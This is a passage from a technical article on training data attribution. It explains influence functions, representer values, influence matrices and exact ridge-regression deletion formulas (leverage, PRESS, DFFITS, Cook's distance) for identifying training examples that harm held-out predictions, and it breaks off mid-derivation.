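# Finding harmful training examples from their influence on held-out predictions: influence functions, representer values and influence matrices

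## What influence on a held-out prediction means

Training data attribution studies how much each training example contributes to a model's later predictions. It grew out of 1970s regression diagnostics, which analysts used to check whether one odd observation was distorting a fitted line, and it now extends to neural networks and language models. One practical aim is to find the training examples that make predictions worse, in order to correct or remove them. In their survey of the field, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) warn that researchers use "influence" in several senses, some of them unrelated. Much of this confusion goes away in a setting simple enough to write down in full.

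### Examples, features and a readout

A supervised model learns from training examples, each of which pairs an input with a label y_j, the value the model should predict. Its builders evaluate it on other pairs that they did not use for training. Each of these pairs is a held-out example, v, and a collection of them is a validation set. A loss measures the gap between prediction and label as a single number, and lower is better. For numerical labels, the usual loss is the squared error (y_v − ŷ_v)², where ŷ_v is the prediction on v. The residual of a training example is the signed gap r_j = y_j − ŷ_j.

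Many models compute a prediction in two steps. The first step turns input j into a list of numbers, the feature vector φ_j. The second step, the readout, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results: ŷ_j = φ_jᵀw. In a neural network, the earlier layers compute the features and the final layer is the readout. Freezing the features means keeping the earlier layers fixed and refitting only the readout weights w. *PARIS* (Camporeale, 2025), which presents a method for pruning the training sets of regression models, splits a network this way.

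Freezing the features makes exact algebra possible, but the results are exact only for the readout fitted to those features. A network trained from scratch on fewer examples would learn somewhat different features, and the final-layer weights from ordinary network training may differ from those of a refitted readout. Camporeale acknowledges both points.

### Ridge regression in two forms

Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimise

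½ Σ_j (φ_jᵀw − y_j)² + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The first part sums the squared errors over the training set. The second part penalises large weights, and the regularisation strength λ > 0 sets how heavily. At the minimum the derivative with respect to w is zero, which gives

Σ_j r_j φ_j = λw.

Let Φ be the matrix with one training feature vector per row, and y the list of training labels. Writing out the residuals and collecting the terms in w gives the weight form of the solution:

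w = A⁻¹Φᵀy, with A = ΦᵀΦ + λI.

The ridge matrix A is also the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves around the minimum.

Dividing the same zero-derivative condition by λ instead gives w = Σ_j α_j φ_j, where α_j = r_j/λ. The weights are thus a mixture of the training feature vectors, and the dual coefficient α_j is the amount of example j in the mixture. An example that the readout fits perfectly has a dual coefficient of zero. Now let K be the kernel matrix, which holds the inner product φ_iᵀφ_j for every pair of training examples. The fitted values are Kα, so λα = y − Kα, and the kernel form follows:

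α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, and ŷ_v = Σ_j α_j φ_vᵀφ_j.

Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk (1998), in *Ridge Regression Learning Algorithm in Dual Variables*, derived this form with Lagrange multipliers and pointed out that each coefficient is proportional to its example's residual. The two forms give identical predictions, but the weight form requires solving one equation per feature and the kernel form one per training example. Saunders and colleagues predicted Boston house prices using a degree-five polynomial kernel on 13 attributes, which stands in for what they count as 371,293 parameters. Each training set held only 401 cases, so the kernel form needed less computation. With few features and many examples, the weight form needs less. Rifkin's lecture slides *Regularized Least Squares* (2006), which use the same halved loss, show how the kernel sum can be replaced by a weight vector when the kernel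 is a plain inner product.

This example can be checked by hand. It has one feature, λ = 1 and three training pairs (feature, label): (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 0). The correct label equals the feature, so the third pair is mislabelled and should be (3, 3). The held-out pair is (2, 2). Here A = 1 + 4 + 9 + 1 = 15 and Φᵀy = 1 + 4 + 0 = 5, so w = 5/15 = 1/3. The fitted values are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the residuals are 2/3, 4/3 and −1. Since λ = 1, the dual coefficients equal the residuals, and the mixture (2/3)·1 + (4/3)·2 − 1·3 gives back w = 1/3. On the held-out pair the readout predicts 2/3 instead of 2, a squared loss of (4/3)² ≈ 1.78. The largest training residual belongs to (2, 2), which is correctly labelled, because the wrong label on the third pair lowers w, so a large residual alone is a poor guide to which example is at fault.

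### Three questions about one training example

To check whether training example j made the prediction on v worse, one can delete j, refit the model and compare the new prediction with the old one. The difference is the deletion effect. For ridge regression, an exact formula gives this effect without refitting.

Influence can also be measured as the rate at which the prediction changes when the weight of training example j in the training loss changes slightly. This rate is the influence function, and it is mostly used to approximate the effect of deleting j. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, wanted to know what would happen without a given training point. Retraining once per point is prohibitively slow, so they used the effect of an infinitesimal change in the point's weight instead. Removing one of n points from an averaged loss changes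 its weight by −1/n, so they multiplied the rate by −1/n to estimate the effect of removal.

Influence can also mean how much training example j contributes to the existing prediction ŷ_v. The kernel form writes ŷ_v as a sum with one term per training example, and the term α_j φ_vᵀφ_j is the representer value of j for v. This measure doesn't involve changing the training set or refitting the model. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) applied this decomposition to the final layer of neural networks.

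The answers can differ widely. Suppose two training examples are identical, each with feature 1 and label 1, and λ = 0.1. The readout predicts 2/2.1 ≈ 0.952 for a held-out input with feature 1, and by symmetry each example has a representer value of half that, 0.476. Deleting one example and refitting lowers the prediction to 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909, a fall of only 0.043, because the remaining example is enough to produce nearly the same fit. Extending the rate of change at the original fit to a full deletion gives an estimated fall of about 0.023. So one example accounts for half of the prediction, but removing it lowers the prediction by less than a twentieth, and the first-order estimate of that fall is too small by almost half. Each number is a correct value of a different quantity, so a reader who mistakes one for another can misjudge an example's influence.

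In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of disagreement in a regularised logistic regression trained on FashionMNIST, a collection of small images of clothing. They ranked training images by the exact effect of removing them, and again by the exact effect of finite increases in their weight. The rankings changed with the intervention. Approximation error cannot explain this, because neither ranking relied on a linear estimate.

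### When an example counts as harmful

A training example is harmful with respect to a given held-out set if deleting it and refitting the model lowers the loss on that set, and helpful if the loss rises. The deletion effect is the loss after refitting minus the loss before deletion, so it is negative for a harmful example.

A training example can be harmful by this definition even if its label is correct. Koh and Liang, who use "harmful" in this sense, trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found a training image labelled 7 that was harmful to a test image of a 7. The two images were so dissimilar to the classifier that training on the first lowered the probability it gave to 7 for the second. Conversely, a mislabelled example may not harm predictions on a particular held-out set.

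Whether a training example is harmful therefore depends on more than the example itself. Li and colleagues argue that influence is defined only once we specify the behaviour to measure, the change to make to the example, and the training process that follows. The definition above specifies deletion as the change but leaves three matters open.

**The held-out set.** A training example can lower the loss on some held-out examples and raise it on others, so its total influence depends on which examples are in the held-out set. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used influence scores for detection in Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. With validation examples from the same dataset, the scores reached an AUC of 0.800, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the same training set but 145 validation examples from another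 preference dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC fell to 0.620.

It is hard to say what a representative validation set for a general-purpose language model would contain. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) avoids the choice by measuring how far an example's update moves the model towards the final parameters of its own training run. This measure is consistent across training, but it does not capture harm as defined above, because an example that helped move the model to a bad final state would score well.

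Whether a training example is harmful can depend on the loss used to score the held-out predictions, even when the refit and the held-out set are the same. Suppose that deleting an example cuts the error on one held-out prediction from 3 to 2 and raises the errors on two others from 0 to 1. The example is harmful under summed squared error, which falls from 9 to 6, but helpful under summed absolute error, which rises from 3 to 4.

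Li and colleagues measured a related effect on real images. They mislabelled a fifth of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and ranked the training images by estimated harm to predictions on 5,000 images with trusted labels. They scored each ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when mislabelled images are ranked nearer the top. A random ranking scored about 0.2. TracIn, a method that adds up gradient products over saved checkpoints, scored 0.349 when it tracked the loss on the trusted images and 0.602 when it tracked the logit, the raw score of the correct class. For LiSSA, an approximation to the influence function, switching from the loss to the logit lowered the score from 0.535 to 0.421. The better measure of behaviour therefore depended on the method, which weakens the case for using the loss by default.

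*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that the change in test loss is the natural ground truth for attribution but requires the held-out label, and that a measure based on the prediction alone can be used when there is no label. Such a measure can show that a training example changes the prediction, but not whether the change is harmful.

Whether a training example is harmful can depend on when training stops. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small two-layer linear network to list the attributes of animals and plants. The network learned broad distinctions first, such as animals from plants, and finer ones later, such as mammals from birds. Early in training, the example "dog" helped the network list the attributes of "sparrow", since both are animals. Later, when the network had to separate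 mammals from birds, "dog" made its predictions for "sparrow" worse. When they retrained the network without individual examples, the losses followed a similar pattern over time.

Hammoudeh and Lowd add that an example's influence can also depend on the architecture, the rest of the training set and the random seed. When training is random, estimating the effect of deleting a single example to within σ takes a number of retrained models that grows as 1/σ². Ridge regression on frozen features avoids this problem because its loss has exactly one minimum, so refitting with the same λ and features always gives the same answer.

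### Reading an influence matrix

An influence matrix has a row for each held-out example and a column for each training example. The entry in row v and column j is the influence of j on v. Statisticians also call the hat matrix an influence matrix. It maps training labels to fitted values, so its rows and columns both correspond to training examples.

A row shows which training examples matter for one prediction, and a column shows how one training example affects predictions across the held-out set. The meaning of a sum depends on which of the three questions the entries were computed to answer. If they are deletion effects on the loss, the sum of a column is the change in total held-out loss from removing that example, so a negative sum means the example is harmful to the set as a whole. A sum near zero can hide large effects of opposite sign, so it is worth looking at the individual entries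 before adding them up.

In the matrix S, which Camporeale calls the representer influence matrix, the entries are representer values, and each row sums to the prediction on one held-out example. The sum of a training example's column doesn't measure whether the example is harmful, because the calculation doesn't use the held-out labels. Setting that column to zero also doesn't give the predictions of a model retrained without the example, because refitting changes the dual coefficients of all the remaining examples.

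### Signs and scales in the literature

Published influence formulas use different sign conventions, so a reader who applies one paper's convention to another paper's scores can delete the most helpful training examples instead of the harmful ones.

| Work | Quantity | Sign for a harmful example |
|---|---|---|
| Hammoudeh and Lowd | held-out loss after deletion minus loss before | negative |
| Lee and colleagues | held-out loss before deletion minus loss after | positive |
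| Koh and Liang | rate of change of held-out loss as the example's weight grows | positive |
| Yeh and colleagues | the example's term in the prediction | either |

Papers also use the word "inhibitory" differently. Yeh and colleagues use it for an example that lowers a score, which is an improvement if the score was too high. Hammoudeh and Lowd use it for an example that makes the model worse.

Errors caused by scaling are harder to notice. In the summed loss ½Σ(φ_jᵀw − y_j)² + (λ/2)‖w‖², deleting an example removes one squared error and leaves λ unchanged. Yeh and colleagues average the loss over the n training examples and write the penalty as λ‖w‖², without the half. For a halved squared error, their λ corresponds to 2nλ in the summed loss, so deleting an example while keeping their λ fixed also weakens the penalty on the remaining data. Koh and Liang include the penalty in each example's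 loss, so deleting an example also removes its share of the penalty.

Papers also define the dual coefficients differently. Saunders and colleagues omit both factors of 1/2 from the loss, which leaves the weights unchanged but makes the coefficients 2r_j instead of r_j/λ. Camporeale starts from the summed loss and the standard coefficients, but later writes α = Φw, which is the vector of fitted values. The paper's own definition gives α = (y − Φw)/λ.

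## Exact deletion formulas for linear and kernel regression, from the 1970s

In the 1970s statisticians found that the effect of deleting any one example can be computed from a single fit. They worked with ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression with λ = 0, and wanted to know whether a few odd rows of data were controlling the fitted weights. In *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, Welsch and Kuh (1977) saw computers as part of the reason such rows went unnoticed. An economist with a desk calculator had handled the numbers closely and was likely to notice the strange ones. By 1977 a large economic model had a thousand equations, and a regression package could fit them before anyone had looked hard at the data. Welsch and Kuh proposed using the same computing power to delete rows one at a time and record how the results changed.

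### Leverage, PRESS, DFFITS and Cook's distance

The fitted values of a linear readout are weighted sums of the training labels, ŷ = Hy, where H = ΦA⁻¹Φᵀ is the hat matrix. Its diagonal entry h_j = φ_jᵀA⁻¹φ_j is the leverage of example j. Raising the label y_j by 1 and refitting raises the fitted value ŷ_j by h_j. Leverage depends on the features, not the labels, and is high for examples with unusual features. In least squares, the leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of features, p, so their average is p/n. Welsch and Kuh flagged any example with leverage above 2p/n. If an example's leverage is 1, the model fits its label exactly, whatever the label is, so one weight is in effect dedicated to that example.

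An example with high leverage can move the fit, but it doesn't necessarily do so. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) uses a set of 13 observations as an illustration. The tenth has the highest leverage, about 0.7, but its label is so close to the fit that deleting it would change almost nothing.

An ordinary residual can be small even when an example strongly affects the fit, because an example with high leverage pulls the fit towards its own label. The leave-one-out residual avoids this problem by comparing the label y_j with the prediction of a readout fitted without example j. It equals r_j/(1 − h_j), where r_j is the ordinary residual and h_j is the leverage, so it doesn't require a second fit. The sum of the squared leave-one-out residuals is the PRESS (prediction sum of squares) statistic, which measures a whole model's error when each label is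 predicted by a fit that did not use it. Welsch and Kuh credited the statistician David Allen with studying the leave-one-out residual.

DFFITS measures how far deleting example j moves that example's own fitted value. The raw change is h_j r_j/(1 − h_j). Welsch and Kuh divided it by the fitted value's estimated standard error, s_(j)√h_j, where s_(j) is the noise level estimated without j. *The REG Procedure*, the regression manual for the statistics package SAS, gives an example with US population figures. The first observation has a leverage of 0.3865, and its residual divided by its standard error is −0.4972. Its DFFITS is −0.4972 × √(0.3865/0.6135) ≈ −0.395, so deleting it would shift its fitted value by about 0.4 standard errors.

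Cook's distance covers all the fitted values at once. It adds up the squared changes that deleting example j causes in the n fitted values, and divides the total by ps², where s² is the estimated noise variance. Cook showed that this reduces to

D_j = (t_j²/p) · h_j/(1 − h_j), with t_j = r_j/(s√(1 − h_j)).

Here t_j, the studentized residual, measures how badly the example fits, and the other factor measures how strongly the fit depends on it. Cook introduced the measure by asking which of four examples matters most to the fit. Their studentized residuals are 1, 1.732, 3 and 5.196, and their leverages are 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. All four tie, because t_j² h_j/(1 − h_j) equals 9 for each. An analyst who sorted by residual would have picked the last example as the most influential, and one who sorted by leverage would have picked the first.

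In a well-known regression of US employment on six economic variables for 1947 to 1962, Cook found that 1956 had the largest studentized residual and 1962 the largest leverage, but 1951 had the largest Cook's distance. Deleting that year would move the weights to the edge of their 35% confidence region. Cook remarked that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War, so the observation may well have been accurate but unusual.

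Cook's paper also applies the same measure to the prediction at any chosen point z, which makes it a forerunner of today's held-out influence scores. Deleting an example never changes the prediction at another point by more than it changes the example's own fitted value, when each change is measured in standard errors of that prediction. An analyst can therefore skip every example whose own fitted value hardly changes, without checking its effect on each prediction.

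These diagnostics soon became standard. David Belsley, Kuh and Welsch published the book *Regression Diagnostics* in 1980, and Cook and Weisberg (1982) followed with *Residuals and Influence in Regression*. Cook had wanted every regression program to print residuals, a measure of leverage and the new distance side by side, and SAS now prints leverage and DFFITS on request. It also prints DFBETAS, the scaled change in each weight, for which the 1980 book recommended a general cutoff of 2 or, adjusted for sample size, 2/√n.

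Such cutoffs flag examples to inspect. They can't establish that an example is harmful in the sense used here, because none of these quantities uses a held-out label. Cook's distance is also squared, so it doesn't show the direction of a change. Welsch and Kuh noted that a flagged row might be helpful. A high-leverage row that is consistent with the rest of the data makes the fitted weights more precise, so removing all such rows wastes information.

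### Deleting one example from a ridge readout

Deleting example j removes φ_jφ_jᵀ from the ridge matrix A and φ_j y_j from Φᵀy. The refitted weights are therefore

w′ = (A − φ_jφ_jᵀ)⁻¹(Φᵀy − φ_j y_j).

The Sherman–Morrison identity gives the inverse of a matrix after a change of this kind:

(A − φ_jφ_jᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + A⁻¹φ_jφ_jᵀA⁻¹/(1 − h_j).

Since A⁻¹Φᵀy = w and φ_jᵀw = ŷ_j, multiplying out gives

w′ = w − A⁻¹φ_j y_j + A⁻¹φ_j (ŷ_j − h_j y_j)/(1 − h_j).

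Over the common denominator 1 − h_j, the terms in h_j y_j cancel and leave

w′ − w = −A⁻¹φ_j r_j/(1 − h_j).

The prediction on a held-out example v is φ_vᵀw, so deletion changes it by

ŷ′_v − ŷ_v = −M_vj r_j/(1 − h_j), where M_vj = φ_vᵀA⁻¹φ_j.

M_vj is the cross-leverage, the weight of training label j in the prediction on v. All the quantities on the right-hand side come from the original fit.

The formula holds for any λ, although its first users had least squares in mind. Welsch and Kuh explained how to apply the diagnostics to ridge regression. A ridge fit is a least-squares fit with p extra rows, one per weight, each with the label 0 and a single non-zero feature equal to √λ. Deleting a real row doesn't change the extra rows, so λ stays the same. The penalty also keeps every leverage below 1, so the formula never divides by zero. In plain least squares, an example with a leverage of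 1 has no well-defined deletion effect, because the remaining data no longer determine the weights.

A shorter argument gives the same result. *Generalization through the Lens of Leave-one-out Error* (Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi, 2022) uses it to prove the formula for the leave-one-out residual. Let e_j be that residual, so that the readout fitted without example j predicts y_j − e_j for it. If we put the example back with y_j − e_j as its label, the readout already fits this label perfectly, so it remains the best fit. Deleting an example therefore has the same effect as lowering its label by e_j. This moves the fitted value from ŷ_j to ŷ_j − h_j e_j, which must equal y_j − e_j, so e_j = r_j/(1 − h_j). Label j has weight M_vj in the prediction on v, so deleting the example changes that prediction by −M_vj e_j.

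### Similarity, misfit and leverage

Cross-leverage measures the similarity between v and j, taking the rest of the training data into account. Suppose 99 training examples have the features (1, 0), one has (0, 1), and λ = 1. Then A is diagonal with entries 100 and 2. A held-out example with features (1, 1) has an inner product of 1 with every training example, so the inner product rates all 100 as equally similar to it. The cross-leverage is 1/100 for each of the 99 and 1/2 for the lone example. The lone example's value is larger because the second weight depends on its label alone, shrunk by the penalty, while the first weight depends on 99 labels.

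The residual r_j is the readout's error on example j. If the readout fits an example exactly, deleting that example changes nothing for a fixed λ > 0, however close it is to v. The remaining factor, 1/(1 − h_j), corrects for the example's influence on its own fit. This factor increases the effect by about 5% when the leverage h_j is 0.05, and tenfold when it is 0.9.

In the previous discussion's pair of identical examples, with λ = 0.1, each example has a leverage of 1/2.1 ≈ 0.476, a cross-leverage of 0.476 with the held-out input, and a residual of 0.048. Deleting one therefore changes the prediction by −0.476 × 0.048/(1 − 0.476) ≈ −0.043, which is small because the residual is small.

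Whether the change is an improvement depends on the held-out label. Write δ for the change in the prediction on v and r_v = y_v − ŷ_v for the error before deletion. The squared loss changes by

(r_v − δ)² − r_v² = −2r_vδ + δ².

Deletion lowers the loss only if it moves the prediction towards the label by less than twice the original error. The δ² term is never negative, so a deletion that moves many predictions a long way can raise the total validation loss even if it moves most of them towards their labels.

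In the example that can be checked by hand, A = 15 and the held-out pair is (2, 2). The readout predicts 2/3 for this pair, so the squared loss is 1.78.

| Deleted pair | Residual | Leverage | Leave-one-out residual | Cross-leverage | New prediction | Change in squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.57 | +0.26 |
| (2, 2) | 1.33 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 0.27 | 0.18 | +1.53 |
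| (3, 0), mislabelled | −1.00 | 0.60 | −2.50 | 0.40 | 1.67 | −1.67 |

Deleting the mislabelled pair changes the prediction by −0.4 × (−1)/(1 − 0.6) = 1.0, from 2/3 to 5/3. Refitting without that pair gives A = 6 and Φᵀy = 5, so w = 5/6 and the prediction is again 5/3. The loss drops from 1.78 to 0.11. Deleting either correct pair makes the prediction worse, so the mislabelled pair is the only harmful one.

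The wrongly labeled pair has the largest leave-one-out residual, though not the largest ordinary residual. But a harmless example can also have a large leave-one-out residual. The correct pair (2, 2) has one of 1.82, and it improves this held-out prediction the most of the three pairs.

Leverage also determines how much the effect of deleting an example differs from that of a small change in its weight. Welsch and Kuh derived how fast the fitted weights change as one row's weight goes from 1 to 0. The rate contains r_j at full weight and r_j/(1 − h_j)² at zero weight. For the mislabelled pair, the true change from deletion is 1.0, but extrapolating from the rate at full weight predicts 0.4, and extrapolating from the rate at zero weight predicts 2.5. Welsch and Kuh preferred deletion, partly because it is a compromise between the two rates. The three figures are far apart here because a leverage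 of 0.6 is very high. At a leverage of 0.01, the largest and smallest would differ by about 2%.

### The kernel form and its cost

When a readout has more features than examples, or when only the kernel is available, the same quantities come from C = (K + λI)⁻¹. This is the matrix that produces the dual coefficients, α = Cy. The hat matrix is KC = I − λC, so 1 − h_j = λC_jj. Since r_j = λα_j, λ cancels and the leave-one-out residual is

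r_j/(1 − h_j) = α_j/C_jj.

Let k_v be the vector of inner products between v and the training examples. The prediction on v is k_vᵀCy, so the entries of k_vᵀC are the cross-leverages, and deleting example j changes the prediction by

−[k_vᵀC]_j α_j/C_jj.

For the mislabelled pair α_j = −1 and C_jj = 0.4, which again gives a leave-one-out residual of −2.5.

The kernel form is also useful when λ is close to zero and the readout can fit every training label. Every residual then approaches 0 and every leverage approaches 1, so r_j/(1 − h_j) approaches 0/0. Bachmann and colleagues derived the limit, which for an invertible K is again α_j/C_jj, now with C = K⁻¹. Deleting an example can therefore have a large effect even when the readout fits its training set perfectly and every residual is zero.

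Computing the whole matrix of deletion effects takes little more work than one fit. With n training examples, m held-out examples and p features, the weight form takes about np² operations to build A, p³ to factorise it, another np² to compute A⁻¹φ_j for every training example, and mnp to compute all the cross-leverages. Scaling each column by r_j/(1 − h_j) then gives the deletion effects. The kernel form takes about n³ operations for the factorisation and mn² for the cross-leverages, plus the work of computing the kernel entries.

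With 10,000 training examples, 1,000 held-out examples and 512 features, the weight form needs roughly ten billion multiplications to compute all ten million deletion effects. Building and solving 10,000 separate regressions would need about 26 trillion. For the kernel form, memory may be a tighter limit than computation, since K alone has n² entries.

### Leave-one-out error in the kernel regime

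Machine learning researchers returned to the leave-one-out formula to study neural networks. Bachmann and colleagues calculated that finding the leave-one-out error of the image network ResNet-152 on the ImageNet dataset would require fitting its 60 million parameters about ten million times. Theorists had shown that a very wide network trained with a small learning rate behaves almost like kernel regression with a fixed kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, and the closed formula applies in this regime. Bachmann and colleagues traced the formula to a 1974 paper by the statistician Mervyn Stone and added a version for classification accuracy.

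They then compared the average leave-one-out error with the error on a separate test set. For the tangent kernel of a five-layer network, the leave-one-out error closely tracked the test error on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, even with about 500 training examples. It still did so when they replaced a growing share of the training labels with random ones and judged the leave-one-out predictions against the original labels.

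Bachmann and colleagues ran a test closer to the frozen readouts considered here. They took networks trained on ImageNet, froze all but the final layer, and fitted that layer to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. ResNet18 classified 67.2% of test images correctly, and the leave-one-out estimate was 67.5%. Across four architectures, with either pretrained or random features, the estimate was within 1.8 percentage points of test accuracy.

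The test conditions favoured agreement because the features came from ImageNet or from random weights, so no deleted CIFAR-10 image had helped to shape them. If a network learned its features from examples that are later deleted, the frozen-feature formula misses that contribution, and the leave-one-out error may be too low. The test also averages over deleted examples, each judged on its own label. An accurate average is reassuring about the readout as a whole, but it doesn't show how well the method ranks individual examples by harm to held-out predictions.

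The same work shows that deleting a single example can have a very large effect when a model with little or no regularisation is just large enough to fit all its training labels. The test error of such a model often spikes at this size and falls again as the model grows further, a pattern known as double descent. Bachmann and colleagues reproduced the spike in leave-one-out error with random features on 5,000 digit images, at a width of about 5,000.

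The formula explains the spike. Just below the point of perfect fit, when K has rank n − 1, the n values of 1 − h_j add up to 1. They average 1/n and some are far smaller, so dividing by them produces very large leave-one-out residuals. An example may then look harmful mainly because the fit is unstable, and a larger λ would shrink its effect without any change to the data.

### When the formula stops being exact

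The deletion formula is exact for deleting one example under squared loss, with fixed features and fixed λ. The effects of single deletions can't be summed to get the effect of deleting several examples together. Practical pipelines break these conditions in small ways. Standardising the features with the training mean and spread makes every feature vector depend slightly on every example. If λ is chosen by cross-validation, refitting without an example may change it.

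The refitted prediction also depends on how the penalty is scaled. If the loss in the hand-checkable example is an average, λ = 1 in the summed form corresponds to a fixed penalty of 1/3 per example. Deleting the mislabelled pair then lowers the summed penalty to 2/3, and the refitted prediction is 1.76 instead of 1.67. The difference vanishes for large training sets, but it can cause small mismatches when someone checks the formula against real refits.

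A logistic readout predicts the probability q_j = 1/(1 + exp(−φ_jᵀw)) that the label is 1. Its training loss has no closed-form minimum, so software finds the weights by repeated Newton steps, each of which treats the loss as a quadratic with the current slope and curvature. In *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, Pregibon (1981) extended the deletion diagnostics to such models and noted that their fits are extremely sensitive to outlying labels and extreme feature values. The usual output of the fit already contains the quantities these diagnostics need, so a well-designed program can produce them with little extra computation.

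The idea is to start from the full fit, remove example j, and take a single Newton step towards the new minimum. At the full fit the slopes of all the terms cancel. Removing example j leaves a slope of (y_j − q_j)φ_j, and the curvature of the remaining loss is A − q_j(1 − q_j)φ_jφ_jᵀ, where the Hessian is now A = Σ_i q_i(1 − q_i)φ_iφ_iᵀ + λI. The Sherman–Morrison identity then gives

w′ ≈ w − A⁻¹φ_j (y_j − q_j)/(1 − h_j), with h_j = q_j(1 − q_j)φ_jᵀA⁻¹φ_j.

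This has the same form as the ridge formula, with the difference between the label and the predicted probability in place of the residual. The leverage now depends on the fit as well as the features. If the readout gives an example a probability q_j close to 0 or 1, then q_j(1 − q_j) is close to zero and so is the example's leverage, however unusual its features are.

One step would be exact if the loss were quadratic. The curvature of a logistic loss changes as the weights move, so the step usually misses the new minimum. For example, a readout fitted without a penalty to ten training examples, all with the single feature 1 and two with the label 1, predicts 0.2. Deleting one of the two positive examples leaves one positive in nine, so the refitted prediction is 0.111. The one-step formula gives 0.125, and the same step without the leverage correction gives 0.132. The error is noticeable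 because the deleted example was half of the evidence for label 1. In a large training set where no example has much leverage, the new minimum is close to the old one, and the error of a single step is much smaller.

### When features are as numerous as examples

The average leverage in least squares is p/n, so leverages can stay large in a large training set if the number of features grows with it. If p stays fixed while n grows, the average leverage goes to zero and A/n converges to a fixed matrix. The influence of an example then depends on its own features and label and on the population the data come from, but not on which other examples are in the training set. With one feature for every two examples, the average leverage is 1/2 however large the dataset becomes, and the influence of one example depends on all the others.

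Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, derived the distribution of influences in this second regime. The analysis covers linear models with a smooth convex loss and a ridge penalty, Gaussian features, and labels that depend on a fixed true weight vector. Cui measured influence by n‖w − w′‖², the scaled squared length of the change in the weights after a deletion. Each example's influence still depends on the rest of the data, but the overall distribution of influences becomes predictable as n and the number of features grow together. To leading order, an example's influence depends on only two numbers that vary between examples, its score under a model fitted without it and its score under the true weights.

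The proof uses a close variant of the one-step correction, which combines the slope at the full fit with the curvature of the remaining data. Its error shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, while the weight change shrinks only like 1/√n. A correction of this type therefore stays accurate for convex losses even when there are as many features as examples.

Squared loss gives the simplest case, although Cui's theorem does not strictly cover it. The influences follow the distribution of a squared Gaussian variable, multiplied by the model's test error and a constant. This is because the exact deletion formula gives the squared length of the weight change as (r_j/(1 − h_j))² φ_jᵀA⁻²φ_j. With Gaussian features of this kind, the second factor is nearly the same for every example, so the differences come from the leave-one-out residuals, whose variance is the test error. A model that predicts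 well therefore has few highly influential examples.

Cui compared the theory for logistic classification with simulations that used 4,000 features and 8,000 examples, and the two agreed well. Most examples had low or moderate influence, and the number of examples fell quickly as influence increased. On average, influence was larger near the decision boundary, where the model is unsure of the class. This supports the common practice in active learning of requesting labels for such examples first.

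At a given distance from the boundary, most examples had little influence and a few had a great deal, a difference lost in the average. The gap between these groups widened with distance, and the influential examples were those that the model misclassified. The logistic formula explains this because, far from the boundary, y_j − q_j is close to zero for a correctly classified example and close to 1 in size for a misclassified one. Searching for bad labels only near the boundary would therefore miss examples whose labels the model confidently contradicts, which are among the most influential.

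A large weight change can improve or worsen predictions, so Cui also measured effects on test error, using frozen neural-network features for handwritten digits and chest X-rays. The experiment added artificial points to the training set at chosen positions in feature space and recorded the change in misclassification. The pattern resembled the one for weight changes in Gaussian data. However, every added point carried the label that a well-trained readout would assign, so the experiment tested which additions help most. It did not test whether mislabelled examples in the same positions do the most damage.

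## Influence functions in machine learning, 2017

The exact deletion formula relies on squared loss. Classifiers and neural networks use other losses, and they often have too many weights for a computer to store the Hessian. In 2017, Koh and Liang proposed using a derivative from robust statistics to estimate deletion effects in such models, and showed how to compute it with the software that trains neural networks.

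### Hampel's influence curve

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot move far. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimate as a function T(P) of the whole data distribution P and studied its first derivative. Mix into P a small share ε of observations that all have the value z. The influence curve is the rate at which the estimate changes as this share grows from zero:

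IF(z) = lim [T((1 − ε)P + εΔ_z) − T(P)]/ε as ε → 0,

where Δ_z is the distribution that always gives z.

The influence curve of a mean μ is z − μ, which is unbounded, so a tiny share of sufficiently extreme values can move the mean any distance. The median's curve is bounded because it depends only on which side of the median z falls. Ridge regression behaves like the mean, because an example's influence grows in proportion to its residual. Debruyne, Hubert and Suykens (2008), in *Model Selection in Kernel Based Regression using the Influence Function*, explain that a loss with a bounded slope, such as Huber's, keeps the influence bounded if the kernel is also bounded.

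The curve also gives a quick estimate of the effect of deleting an observation. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4. The value 10 has an influence of 10 − 4 = 6 and makes up a fifth of the data, so the estimated change in the mean from deleting it is −6/5 = −1.2. The mean actually falls by 1.5, to 2.5. A mean is a least-squares fit with one constant feature, so each of the five values has a leverage of 1/5. Dividing −1.2 by 1 − 1/5 gives the exact change of −1.5.

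Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, trace precursors of influence functions to the 1940s and credit Jaeckel, who described the same approximation in 1972 under the name infinitesimal jackknife. Cook (1986) objected to using the influence curve for regression diagnostics because it relies on the true distribution behind the data, and thought it might be more of a hindrance than a help. An analyst with a single dataset can replace the true distribution with the observed examples, each with weight 1/n. Cook and Weisberg's *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* had studied this empirical version in 1980. Koh and Liang credit Hampel for the technique in one version of their paper and Cook and Weisberg in another.

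### From one example's weight to a held-out loss

Let L_i(w) be the loss on training example i of a model with weights w, and let R(w) = (1/n) Σ_i L_i(w) be the average. Training finds the weights ŵ that minimise R. To measure the influence of example j, add a small extra weight ε to its loss, and let w_ε minimise R(w) + εL_j(w). At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

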